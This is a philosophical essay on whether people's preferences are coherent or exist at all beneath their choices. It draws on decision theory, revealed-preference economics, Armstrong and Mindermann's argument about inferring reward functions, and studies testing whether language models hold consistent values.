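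Bossert and Suzumura show that a formal test of choices can allow for manners. They list which options a norm forbids in each situation. In the guest's case, the norm forbids taking the last apple. They then ask whether any ranking of the options puts what she chose at least as high as everything else she was permitted to choose. Her own preferences provide one, since she likes the apple she took better than the other one, and either apple better than nothing. So the test can count her choices as consistent while still holding them to some standard, as long as someone specifies the norm.

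### If any difference can separate two options

Maurice's defence works by splitting one option into two. If we may split options whenever we like, we can defend anyone. Suppose we describe each of the tenant's houses by what he would be turning down:

- the large house instead of the medium > the medium instead of the large;
- the medium house instead of the small > the small instead of the medium;
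- the small house instead of the large > the large instead of the small.

There are now six options, and each appears only once. Transitivity applies only when the same option appears in two preferences, so Maurice can't violate it here. We could split the options this way for any set of choices between pairs, including those of someone who picks by tossing a coin. Philosophers call this the triviality problem, and Mamou calls it the "emptiness problem". If any difference may separate two options, nobody's behaviour is ever incoherent, and we learn nothing about Maurice by finding that his is coherent.

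Norms lead to the same problem. Bossert and Suzumura's method accepts any list of forbidden options, so someone defending a person's choices could claim that on each occasion a norm forbade everything except what the person took. Every choice would then count as consistent. Bossert and Suzumura say they aren't endorsing arbitrary norms, but their method doesn't identify which norms a person really follows.

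Defenders of transitivity also face this problem. Filipović explains in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that philosophers have found cases in which someone seems to violate transitivity for good reasons. Defenders often reply that a finer description of the options would remove the violation. Broome warns that if this reply is always available, transitivity becomes empty, because no preferences could violate it. The theories that allowed a new fragment of belief for every action, or a new logic for every Zande inference, had a similar problem.

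### Which differences count?

Broome proposed two solutions. The first counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If looking like a coward is a good enough reason to prefer one way of staying at home to the other, Maurice has four options and his preferences are coherent. If it isn't, he has only three options and his preferences form a circle. The second solution lets us split options freely, but requires people to be indifferent between two versions of an option unless the difference justifies a preference. If nothing justifies preferring one way of staying at home to the other, Maurice has to value them equally. But he ranks them at opposite ends of his four options, so his preferences are still incoherent.

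Either solution removes the coin-tosser's defence, since it isn't rational to care about a house merely because it was the alternative to some other house. But someone has to decide what it is rational to care about. Two observers could agree about everything Maurice does and feels, yet disagree about whether he is coherent, because one thinks a reputation for courage matters and the other thinks it is vanity. Their disagreement seems to be about values, and it is hard to see how Maurice's coherence could then be a fact about him.

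Broome knew that his solutions would be unwelcome to followers of David Hume, who wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of your finger. Mamou describes a moderate Humean as someone who accepts any preference as rational if it is consistent with the person's other preferences. Broome argued that a moderate Humean can't call it irrational to care about some difference between two options, because that would mean condemning a single preference on its own. She therefore can't limit the splitting of options, and has to accept any pattern of preferences.

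Mamou thinks the moderate Humean does have a way out. Decision theorists start from a description of the options that is supposed to include everything the person cares about, so a moderate Humean can ask whether a difference matters to Maurice without asking whether it ought to. Decision theory alone can't establish whether his options have been described correctly, and Mamou thinks we need a separate theory for that.

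Mamou's approach seems better than Broome's for deciding whether an incoherence belongs to a person. If Maurice really minds looking like a coward, the two ways of staying at home are different things to him, and his preferences are consistent even if he is vain. An interpreter can conclude this without sharing his values, just as she can work out what a man believes about witches without believing in them. Whether he is consistent is still a substantive question, as long as we have evidence beyond the circular preferences we are trying to explain that he cares about the difference.

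It is harder to say exactly what the evidence should be. James Dreier suggested asking Maurice to imagine choosing between mountaineering and "staying home when the alternative was Rome". Maurice could never face this choice in real life, because if he could go mountaineering, then mountaineering would be an alternative to staying home. Dreier thought that if Maurice would prefer staying home in the imaginary case, his original preferences were rational.

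Mamou's counterexample is a woman called Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers staying at home to Rome, because going to Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. For her, there are two ways of going to Rome, depending on whether she could have stayed at home, but only one way of staying at home. Her preferences seem as sensible as Maurice's, yet we have no reason to think she would pass Dreier's test.

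We could adapt the test by asking each of them about the option that changes. Maurice should prefer staying at home after refusing Rome to staying at home after refusing the mountains, and Mauricette should prefer Rome without the homesickness. Mamou considers a similar extension and objects that it would require people to check many imaginary comparisons before they could claim to be rational. He also doubts that Maurice should have to prove anything, and asks why we should start by believing an experimenter who says there are three options when Maurice says there are four.

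We shouldn't start by believing the experimenter, but we needn't start by believing Maurice either. Both make claims about what matters to Maurice. The experimenter can't show that his preferences are inconsistent by assuming that the two ways of staying at home are the same to him, and Maurice can't show that they are consistent just by giving the two options different names.

### When only the description changes

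Sometimes two options differ only in how they are described. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, repeat an old story about the credit card lobby, which supposedly insisted that shops call any difference between cash and card prices a discount for cash, never a surcharge for credit. A customer who pays $103 by card when the cash price is $100 pays the same amount under either name. If she would accept the missed discount but refuse the surcharge, we could defend her preferences as consistent by saying that a surcharge feels like a fine and she dislikes being fined. That may be true, but if we show her both price lists together and she says the difference is silly, this defense loses its best evidence, which would have been her own testimony.

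Cailloux and Destercke say that someone prefers one thing to another only if the attraction lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in the context. They count a change as irrelevant if it doesn't alter the outcomes, their probabilities or the features people are judging them by. This definition makes explicit what counts as the same option, and whether someone has reversed a preference depends on what the researcher includes in the description of each option.

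One study they report compared two programmes for cleaning a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean it partly for $250,000. When researchers asked 104 people to choose between them, 48% chose the complete clean-up. They gave another 170 people the same problem with one figure missing, and asked what figure would make the two programmes equally good. The researchers used each answer to work out which of the original programmes the person should prefer, and for only 12% of people was it the complete clean-up.

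Each person in this study answered only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least 36% of people would favour different programmes depending on how a researcher asked. People care about pollution and money here, and both programmes had the same effects and costs in either version, so it would be strange to say that a clean beach is a different thing for someone choosing between programmes than for someone filling in a missing number.

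Cailloux and Destercke think that people often have no settled preference between a particular pair of options, so these people's inconsistent answers need not reveal two conflicting preferences. They quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who observed in 1969 that people who face the same choice repeatedly often don't pick the same option every time. That variation alone could be random noise around a definite preference. But changes of wording or procedure shift people's answers in a predictable direction, and Cailloux and Destercke take this as better evidence that people had no definite preference. Experiments on anchoring, in which an arbitrary number affects what people will pay, also raise the question of whether people had a definite preference to begin with.

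Someone's preferences might also be incomplete, rather than incoherent or coherent once the options are properly described, much as a person with mixed dispositions may only half believe something. Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, reported that thinking about a problem in a different way led him to change his preference. He may have been correcting a mistake, or he may have been making up his mind for the first time.

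### Two shopping trips

Economists have a way to measure how incoherent someone's choices are, which starts from what they buy. Suppose a woman buys coffee and tea on Monday and again on Tuesday, at different prices:

| Day | Price of coffee | Price of tea | What she buys | What it costs | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 4 coffees, 1 tea | 9 | 6 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 2 | 1 coffee, 4 teas | 9 | 6 |

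On Monday she spent 9, when she could have bought Tuesday's combination for 6. Economists say she revealed a preference for Monday's combination. On Tuesday she again spent 9, when Monday's combination would have cost 6, so she revealed the opposite preference.

If someone buys a combination of goods x at prices p when they could have afforded y, then x is "directly revealed preferred" to y. In symbols, p·x ≥ p·y, where p·x is the cost of x. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* sets out a rule called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, under which, if a chain of such preferences leads from x to y, the person must not have bought y when x was strictly cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that someone's purchases obey this rule if and only if there is some way of assigning values to combinations of goods on which they bought the best they could afford every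 time.

Our shopper breaks the rule, and Afriat also devised an index of how badly she breaks it. We shrink each day's budget to a fraction e of what she spent and find the largest e at which the violation disappears. The violation remains while the reduced budget, 9e, exceeds the 6 that the other combination costs. It disappears when 9e = 6, so her index is 6/9, or about 0.67. Someone with no violations scores 1.

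Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index as a measure of waste, because a low score means that someone could have been as well off for less money. Suppose the shopper's tastes were the same on both days. If she likes Monday's combination at least as much as Tuesday's, then on Tuesday she spent 9 when 6 would have bought her something at least as good. If she likes Tuesday's better, she made the same mistake on Monday. Either way, she wasted a third of her money on one of the days.

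This reasoning assumes that her tastes stayed the same, meaning that a cup of tea was the same good on Monday and Tuesday. If we instead count each drink as a different good on each day, there are four goods, and Tuesday's tea wasn't for sale on Monday. We then can't infer from Monday's purchase how she ranks Tuesday's combination. The violation disappears and her score rises to 1, even though her purchases and the prices are unchanged.

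If she woke up on Tuesday with a sore throat, tea was worth more to her that day, and we should describe the goods this way. If the only difference is the day, the new description is as empty as the tenant's six houses. We can't tell from her receipts which of these is true. Anyone who tries to infer a reward function (a numerical score for how much she values each outcome) from her behaviour would also have to settle this first.

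### How inconsistent are ordinary people?

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) measured how people score by giving 25 online choices to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each choice, participants divided a budget between two accounts. The price of a point could differ between the accounts, and prices changed from choice to choice. At the end, the computer randomly picked one choice and one of its two accounts, and paid the participant 25 cents for each point in that account.

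The average score on Afriat's index was 0.881, so the budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's violations. For comparison, *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* reports an average of 0.60 for 25,000 simulated participants who chose at random in a different experiment with choices of this kind. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the index depends on how many choices people make and at what prices, but the Dutch participants clearly weren't choosing at random. They were less consistent than an earlier group of students and staff at Berkeley, who averaged 0.954 even though they made 50 choices each, which gave them more chances to be inconsistent.

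Choi and colleagues list several reasons people might violate the rule. They might move the mouse to the wrong place, miscalculate, or rely on a simple shortcut because the problem is hard. Or something that matters to them, like the shopper's sore throat, might change between choices without the experimenter knowing. Only the last would excuse the violation. It is less plausible here than in a shop, because the experiment was designed to keep what participants knew and believed the same throughout. Anyone defending a low scorer this way would need to explain what changed for her between, say, the twelfth choice and the thirteenth.

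The same study also shows how much the description matters. Because each account was equally likely to pay out, 60 points in the first and 30 in the second is the same gamble as 30 in the first and 60 in the second. So Choi and colleagues recalculated the scores after adding a mirror image of every choice, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

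The shopping example works the same way. Buying four points in the expensive account and one in the cheap account, at prices of 2 and 1, matches the shopper's Monday purchase. The mirror image of that choice matches her Tuesday purchase. On the first count, a participant could score a perfect 1 by always putting everything in the first account, even when points there cost more. Adding the mirror images shows that this wastes money.

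The choices were the same in both counts. The counts differ only because the economists stopped treating payment from the first account and payment from the second as different things to want. They had a good reason, since it is hard to see why anybody would care which account paid them. But a participant who thought one account was lucky would care, and by the standard I have suggested, her preference would be odd but not incoherent.

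The scores are related to things outside the experiment. On average, older participants scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people with low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than those with high incomes. The gaps by education and sex were smaller. Choi and colleagues also compared each household's wealth with the score of whoever managed its finances. Among households with similar incomes, education and family circumstances, those whose manager scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth. The published version, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), gives the same range.

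This result is some evidence that the scores reflect something about the participants, because we wouldn't expect violations to predict how much money people have if they came only from the way economists describe options. The main estimate is not very precise, since it comes from 517 households, and it doesn't establish that inconsistent choices made anyone poorer. The link hardly changed when Choi and colleagues added further controls for differences in people's circumstances, preferences and beliefs, but they accept that no study can control for everything.

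If a low score reflects a stable trait, someone who scores low today should also score low compared with other people next month. Nitsch et al. (2022) examined this with eight datasets covering more than 1,600 participants, including a preregistered replication, and found that the scores had low reliability. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Why It Pays to Be Sceptical About Behaviour Tests*, Nitsch describes the tests' ability to tell individuals apart as "moderate to poor".

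Reliability can be low even if each person's consistency changes little over time. It measures the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Nitsch and his colleagues attributed the low reliability mainly to how little people differ from one another, and less to measurement error. Suppose each person's score typically moves by 0.02 from one occasion to the next. If people's usual scores also differ by only about 0.02, half of the variation is lasting (0.02² ÷ (0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.5), and the ranking will change a good deal on a retest. If their usual scores differed by 0.10, reliability would be about 0.96 and the ranking would barely change.

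An unreliable score can still be related to wealth across hundreds of households, because random error usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is. But it is a poor basis for calling one person more inconsistent than another. If the shopper scores 0.85 this week and her neighbour scores 0.90, their order could well be reversed next month.

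## Is there a fact about which preferences lie underneath?

The shopper's receipts showed that she had wasted money, assuming her tastes stayed the same, but not what those tastes were. Writers who call people's values brittle usually mean the preferences that lie behind a person's mistakes, framing effects and noise, which are steadier than one week's purchases. To find out whether these underlying preferences are brittle, we first need to know what makes it true that someone has them.

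Computer scientists face this problem when they try to build machines that act on people's values. Hardly anyone can write down what they value as a formula, so one proposal, inverse reinforcement learning, has a machine infer that formula, called a reward function, from a person's behaviour. Most versions assume that people choose what they value most, apart from random slips. But someone who smokes every day and wishes he could stop is not slipping at random, and a machine that relied on this assumption would infer that he values smoking.

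### Three accounts of Ruth

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner. The reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those rewards into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. The result is a policy, π = p(R), which specifies what the person does in every situation. An observer can see the policy but wants to know the reward function.

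Suppose Ruth only ever faces two situations. A friend asks what she thinks of his hideous flat, and she praises it. A stranger asks whether the car she is selling has any faults, and she admits that the radiator leaks. Here are three accounts of why she does these things:

| Account | Praising the flat | Criticising the flat | Hiding the leak | Admitting the leak | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
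| Rational | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and always acts this way |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lowest reward |

Three accounts of what Ruth wants fit her behaviour perfectly. On the rational account, she wants to do what she does. On the indifferent account, she doesn't want anything. On the anti-rational account, she hates both flattering her friend and owning up to the stranger, and she does them because she always does what she least wants to do.

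Watching Ruth for longer wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. We can construct the same three accounts for any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, if only by ignoring the rewards. So Ruth's behaviour can't refute the claim that her deepest wish is to insult her friends.

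A machine that guesses wrongly about someone's preferences could do a lot of harm. Suppose it has to choose between two actions on Ruth's behalf, one worth 1 to her and the other −1, and can't tell which is which. A wrong choice leaves her 2 worse off than the right one, so tossing a coin leaves her 1 worse off on average, which is half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that generalises this. Whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that the person's behaviour doesn't rule out.

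The same problem arises with sensible accounts, not only with the anti-rational one, which nobody would take seriously. Perhaps Ruth values honesty above everything and lost her nerve when she saw her friend's hopeful face. Or perhaps she values kindness more than honesty in small matters and did what she wanted. Both accounts fit her behavior equally well, and they resemble the literal and loose readings of her rule about lying.

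### Why the simplest account may be absurd

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then show that the absurd accounts are about as simple as an account can be:

- Any account that fits Ruth already determines her policy, because we get the policy by applying the planner to the rewards. So a program for the account needs only a short extra step to produce the policy.
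- Another short step turns the policy into any of the three accounts in the table. For the rational one, we give 1 to whatever Ruth does and 0 to everything else, and have her take the highest reward.
- Each of the three is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest account of any kind. If the simplest takes 10,000 bits and the extra steps take 100, none of the three needs more than 10,100.

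They also show that we can reverse any account with almost no added complexity. On one account, Ruth values kindness. We can put a minus sign in front of every reward and have the planner read every reward as its negative. On the new account, she detests kindness and does the opposite of what she wants. Her behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer, so simplicity is no reason to prefer the original account.

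The proof depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of Ruth is the single character "0" and every other account is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which the extra steps are short, as they are in ordinary ones. They prove only that Occam's razor doesn't rule out the absurd accounts. They also conjecture that sensible accounts are considerably more complex than absurd ones, because a sensible account has to include the exact size of every bias, such as how much more an arbitrary number affects what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. If they are right, Occam's razor favours the absurd accounts.

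Some obvious repairs fail. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference, nor does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the rewards. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex would exclude the three accounts in the table, but not accounts that switch between absurd ones depending on the situation.

We can't find out what Ruth wants from a complete record of her behaviour and a preference for short theories, but this doesn't prove that there is no fact about what she wants. Philosophers who think of desires as internal states can reply that the fact is inside her. Interpretationists can reply that Davidson never relied on simplicity alone, since the principle of charity would exclude the anti-rational Ruth at once. Armstrong and Mindermann would accept charity as an example of what they call a normative assumption, an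 assumption about what people want or how rational they are that we can't derive from observation. But an interpreter who takes charity to its limit arrives at the rational account, on which Ruth never makes a mistake, and that account is no more informative than defending circular preferences by splitting every option in two.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

We could try to choose between accounts by asking people which of Ruth's actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann object that the answer would depend on whom we asked. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. Asking Ruth herself might not settle it either, because people's judgments of their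 own values can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an account of someone's preferences also reflects facts about whoever gave it, such as their culture, their personality and how they were asked.

Disagreement doesn't by itself show that there is no right answer. Doctors disagreed about what causes stomach ulcers, and some of them were right. But the doctors could run more tests, whereas in this argument people already know everything Ruth does and still disagree about what it means.

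People also agree a great deal about what others want. Almost everyone who sees a man patting his pockets outside a locked door thinks he wants his keys. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share many normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give examples in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. One is that someone red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that a person's moral values matter more than their tastes. They think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand.

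Gorman and Armstrong also describe a model website that recommends one video a day. Each user has five preferences and five weaknesses, such as a weakness for cliffhangers, and is more likely to finish a video that matches all ten. Users finish about 77% of the videos when the system knows all ten and aims only to keep them watching, and about 46% when it picks whatever they would most enjoy. They count only the preferences when they calculate how much users benefit, and by that measure the first system leaves users worse off and the second leaves them better off.

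But in this model, preferences and weaknesses affect what people watch in the same way. Swapping the labels, so that the love of cliffhangers was a preference and the love of a good plot a weakness, would not change how likely each user is to finish any given video. Gorman and Armstrong know which are the preferences only because they wrote the model.

### Adding assumptions and testing them

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built assumptions about people's mistakes into an algorithm in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). The algorithm allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a kind of impatience in which a reward d days away might count for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 counts for only $55. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32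 is about 3.4 and 100/31 is about 3.2. But when the thirtieth day arrives, she will prefer the $100.

In their main example, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to another branch slightly nearer to where she started. One explanation is that she preferred the café and didn't foresee the temptation. Beth, who has similar preferences but knows herself better, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

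The algorithm calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness are, given Alice's route. If her beliefs about the restaurants are accurate, the most probable explanations are that she behaves very erratically or that she likes the café somewhat more than doughnuts. If she had liked the café less, she wouldn't have set out for it, and if she had liked it much more, she would have walked past the doughnut shop.

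Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm with human judges in three experiments:

- They showed 120 people one of the two routes, after two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. People gave the highest ratings to the explanation that Alice gave in to temptation or that Beth avoided it.
- They asked 71 people to explain one of the routes in their own words, without telling them what the walker knew or had chosen before. The algorithm and the participants agreed on the three likeliest explanations of each route. Both favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation. One participant suggested that Alice hadn't known about the nearer doughnut shop.
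- They showed 50 people a walker who chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 59% that she preferred the café, and 54% of people thought that she did.

Evans and colleagues call that 54% a majority, but their margin of error is 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly divided. The result still counts against the idea that people simply assume someone prefers whatever she chooses most often.

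The experiments show that the algorithm's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but they can't show that either are right about Alice, who is a figure on a grid and has no preferences. Evans and colleagues recognise this limit, since they call for a standard other than human judgment. The algorithm also rules out an anti-rational Alice, because the most irrational planner it allows chooses at random.

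We can still partly test its assumptions. If Alice has a weakness for doughnuts, she might start taking Beth's route once she learns this about herself, and she might be glad if the shop closed. If she just hadn't known about the nearer branch, we'd expect her to go there next time. We can use such predictions to decide between two sensible accounts, but not between a sensible account and its reversal, because both lead to the same predictions.

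### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that evidence from inside a person might help. Suppose a poker player holds a full house, and her opponent, Bob, can beat it only with four tens. The cards make that unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She may stay in the hand because she wants to win his money and is going by the cards. Or she may stay in because she wants to seduce him by letting him win, and is going by his confidence. She makes the same move in both cases, even though her reward in one is the negative of her reward in the other.

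If the player is a computer program, we can read the code. One program estimates the player's chance of winning from the cards and stays in if that chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below one half. We can then tell whether the player wants money or wants Bob, as long as the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean. To read a brain this way, we would need to know what its states represent. Representationalists face the same difficulty when they explain what gives a stored belief its content.

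I think the meaning of "want" rules out the anti-rational account. A state that regularly makes Ruth avoid something is not a desire for that thing in any ordinary sense. If we say she wants to insult her friends when everything in her mind works to prevent it, we are probably misusing the word rather than discovering a hidden wish. This argument relies on an assumption about what wanting is, and it doesn't tell us whether Ruth lost her nerve in her friend's flat or was being kind, since both are ordinary things for a person to do.

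### The rational agent inside the shopper

Economists have a similar dispute about people whose choices depend on context. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others first received the mug and said at which prices they would sell it. Both groups could leave with either the mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers.

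Many behavioural economists treat such effects as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists who use it, they argue, attribute every mistake to the shell without explaining how the agent inside thinks.

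They ask which choice the rational agent would make. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. A hungry worker thinks more about how filling a Mars bar is. The time of day seems a poor reason to change next week's snack, but that doesn't tell us whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake. Likewise, the two prices for the mug are odd together, but we don't know from that which one is wrong.

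The economist Maurice Allais devised a case in which the inconsistency is harder to see. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Let u be the value someone places on a prize, with u(nothing) = 0. If they maximise expected u, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2.5 million), and the second implies the reverse. Expected utility theory requires them to change one of the preferences, but it doesn't specify which.

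Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs confused him, we can safely say that he wanted to pay less. We can call this a mistake because the two options can be ranked objectively by price, but mugs and snacks have no such ranking. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", aim to make people better off by their own judgment. Yet they write that when the layout of a cafeteria affects what customers choose, the customers' true preferences "do not formally exist".

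Defenders of the approach deny that it requires an agent inside the person. In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom they had criticised, doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes how well a person reasons from how well their attitudes fit together, and argues that economists need only the second to purify preferences. That removes the implausible psychology, but it doesn't determine a price for the mug, because a student would be coherent whether they valued it at $3.12 in both situations or at $7.12 in both.

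### Doing without underlying preferences

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to judge what is good for people without asking what they really want. Roughly, x is "unambiguously chosen" over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If a student would always take the mug over $2 and $9 over the mug, however we asked, we should respect both choices. If her choice between the mug and $5 depends on whether we gave her the mug first, we can't tell from her choices which is better for her, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that ambiguity.

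The rule also works for Davidson's tenant, whose preferences among three houses form a circle but who takes the large one when all three are available. He never chose the medium house when he could have had the large one, or the small one when he could have had the medium, so those two comparisons are unambiguous. He sometimes chose the small house over the large one and sometimes the reverse, so the rule drops that comparison, which removes the circle.

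This happens with every circle of preferences, as long as the person's choices from the whole set count too. They have to choose something from the set, and whatever they choose, they pass over the option they supposedly prefer to it.

Bernheim and Rangel still have to decide which differences belong to the options and which are only circumstances of choosing. They suggest considering what would happen if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A green car is green whoever chooses it, so its colour belongs to the option, but "chosen by her on Monday" no longer applies if someone else chooses, so it is a circumstance. They admit that other economists may classify some differences differently, and that if we included every conceivable circumstance, people's choices might conflict so often that they gave us almost no guidance.

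Armstrong and Mindermann's argument doesn't refute this method. If Ruth were anti-rational, respecting her choices would always give her what she least wanted, but Bernheim and Rangel can answer that they respect choices as choices, not as evidence of underlying preferences. Their method therefore gives us no underlying preferences that could be brittle, only a set of comparisons that shrinks as a person's choices depend more on circumstances.

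### Several models of one person

Turchin, who writes about AI safety, claims that human values are useful descriptions, not real objects. He compares them to a mountain with several summits, which we could count as one, two or three mountains depending on how finely we look. He thinks values would exist independently of observers only if we could find them written as rules somewhere in the brain. He also argues that values predict behaviour poorly. In a 1973 experiment he cites, about 10% of theology students hurrying to give a sermon stopped to help a man lying in their path, compared with 63% of those who had time to spare.

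Turchin sets too strict a standard. Some people want to stay dry, even though nobody has found a rule about umbrellas written in a brain. We can choose how many mountains to count, but not how high the summits are or how deep the valleys. The students' behaviour shows that hurry matters a great deal, but not that they didn't care about helping. Even Turchin accepts that descriptions of values aren't arbitrary, and that what people say about their preferences is real enough.

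In *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner tries to work with several descriptions of a person at once. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide to what we want once we try to maximise it. Scores on a 100-question test may reflect how much pupils know until schools start teaching only those 100 answers. Steiner argues that we have no unique true values, although people who worry about machines that learn our values often imagine one maximising a measure that differs slightly from them. To ascribe any values to a person, we have to decide, for example, what to do when they say different things at different times. He proposes comparing models of the person with one another, rather than with a true set of values, and trusting them less where they disagree.

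Suppose ten models of your tastes rate a strange new meal out of 10. Nine give it 2 and the tenth gives it 1,000. The average is 101.8, so a machine that went by the average would serve it to you. Steiner would give more weight to the pessimistic models and keep to meals on which the models broadly agree. He thinks this caution makes sense only if no single model is the true one. If one of them were true and we didn't know which, he says, we should average their ratings, weighted by how probable each model is.

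The decisions Steiner lists show that the best model of a person is hard to find, but they don't show that no best model exists. He prefers models that predict a lot for their size, which is close to Dennett's test for real patterns. If several models pass that test equally well, he has good reason to keep them all, but if one is clearly better, he has much less reason to treat the others as its equals.

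### What could be brittle?

If preferences exist only under a description, whether only the description can be brittle depends on the kind of brittleness.

A person's answers can be unstable however we interpret her preferences. Suppose the same student would refuse to sell her mug for $5 but would take $5 over a mug she didn't yet own. Her answer changes with the way we put the question on the rational, indifferent and anti-rational accounts alike, because all of them have to fit what she does. But we can't infer that her values are unstable, since that is true only on some accounts. She may steadily value the things she owns more than the things she doesn't. She may value the mug at one price and misjudge it when selling. Or she may have had no price in mind until we asked.

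The same goes for cases where reflection could lead someone to different conclusions. If Ruth would settle on a strict rule after hearing one argument first, but a lenient rule after hearing another first, every account has to include that fact about how she would respond. The accounts could still differ on whether she had changed her values or discovered them.

Fragility to specify is different, because it concerns what we lose by describing someone's values slightly wrongly. A description can be wrong only if there is a fact about what those values are. If Ruth has definite underlying preferences, we can ask how much we would lose through a small error in describing them. If she has none, we can only compare one acceptable description with another, as Steiner does. Two models of her may match on flats and used cars but differ greatly on a world where machines constantly flatter everyone.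 It would then be dangerous to rely on either model in that world. But the difference wouldn't show that anything in Ruth is fragile, because she may simply have no view yet about such a world.

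## Does a contradiction make a person's values collapse?

Someone who can't put a steady price on a coffee mug still has plenty of other values. But some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a system with contradictory moral beliefs has no definite values for anyone to work with. The same argument would apply to Ruth. If it succeeded, she would have hardly any values, and we could stop asking in which sense they are brittle.

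### Machines that argue both sides

Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, tested whether language models keep the same position when prompts favor opposite sides of an issue. They built 114,745 pairs of prompts from the controversy sections of Wikipedia articles. In one pair, the first prompt asks a model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers overall, and the other asks why it believes that sweatshops are a necessary part of economic development. Another model judges whether the two answers agree. The models in the main comparison scored between about 7 and 69 out of 100. A later revision of the paper says that an agent with contradictory beliefs "has no functional value system", though a footnote requires consistency only within one context.

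The prompts specify what to defend, so a model that defends both sides may just be arguing assigned positions, as debaters do. The scoring also gives full marks for refusing to answer either prompt. A model that refused everything would score 100 without expressing any values, so a high score doesn't show that a model has a value system.

A low consistency score doesn't show that a model lacks a value system. The lowest scorer, at 7.42, was a model with no training beyond predicting text, and it argued for almost anything it was prompted to. Yet Gupta and colleagues found that even this model's answers leaned towards accountability and equity, and away from marginalising people, compared with the values that the prompts invited. That lean, whether or not we call it a value system, persisted despite about as much contradiction as the test can detect.

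In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) prompted three fairly small models to answer from a fixed ethical standpoint, such as that of a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for everyone's happiness. Each model answered three versions of the same moral problem. The researchers turned the answers into logical formulas and compared them in pairs. In the worst case, 78% of the pairs were inconsistent, and the researchers concluded that aligning such a system with human values "becomes a moving target".

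If the answers conflicted only over yes or no, the rate could not reach 78%. Among three yes-or-no answers, at least two must match, so at most two of the three pairs (67%) can conflict. Nokhiz and colleagues also count answers that reach the same outcome from premises that exclude each other. For example, a man might keep a promise on both Monday and Tuesday but give inconsistent reasons: on Monday, that he must keep it whatever the consequences, and on Tuesday, that only consequences matter and breaking it would do harm.

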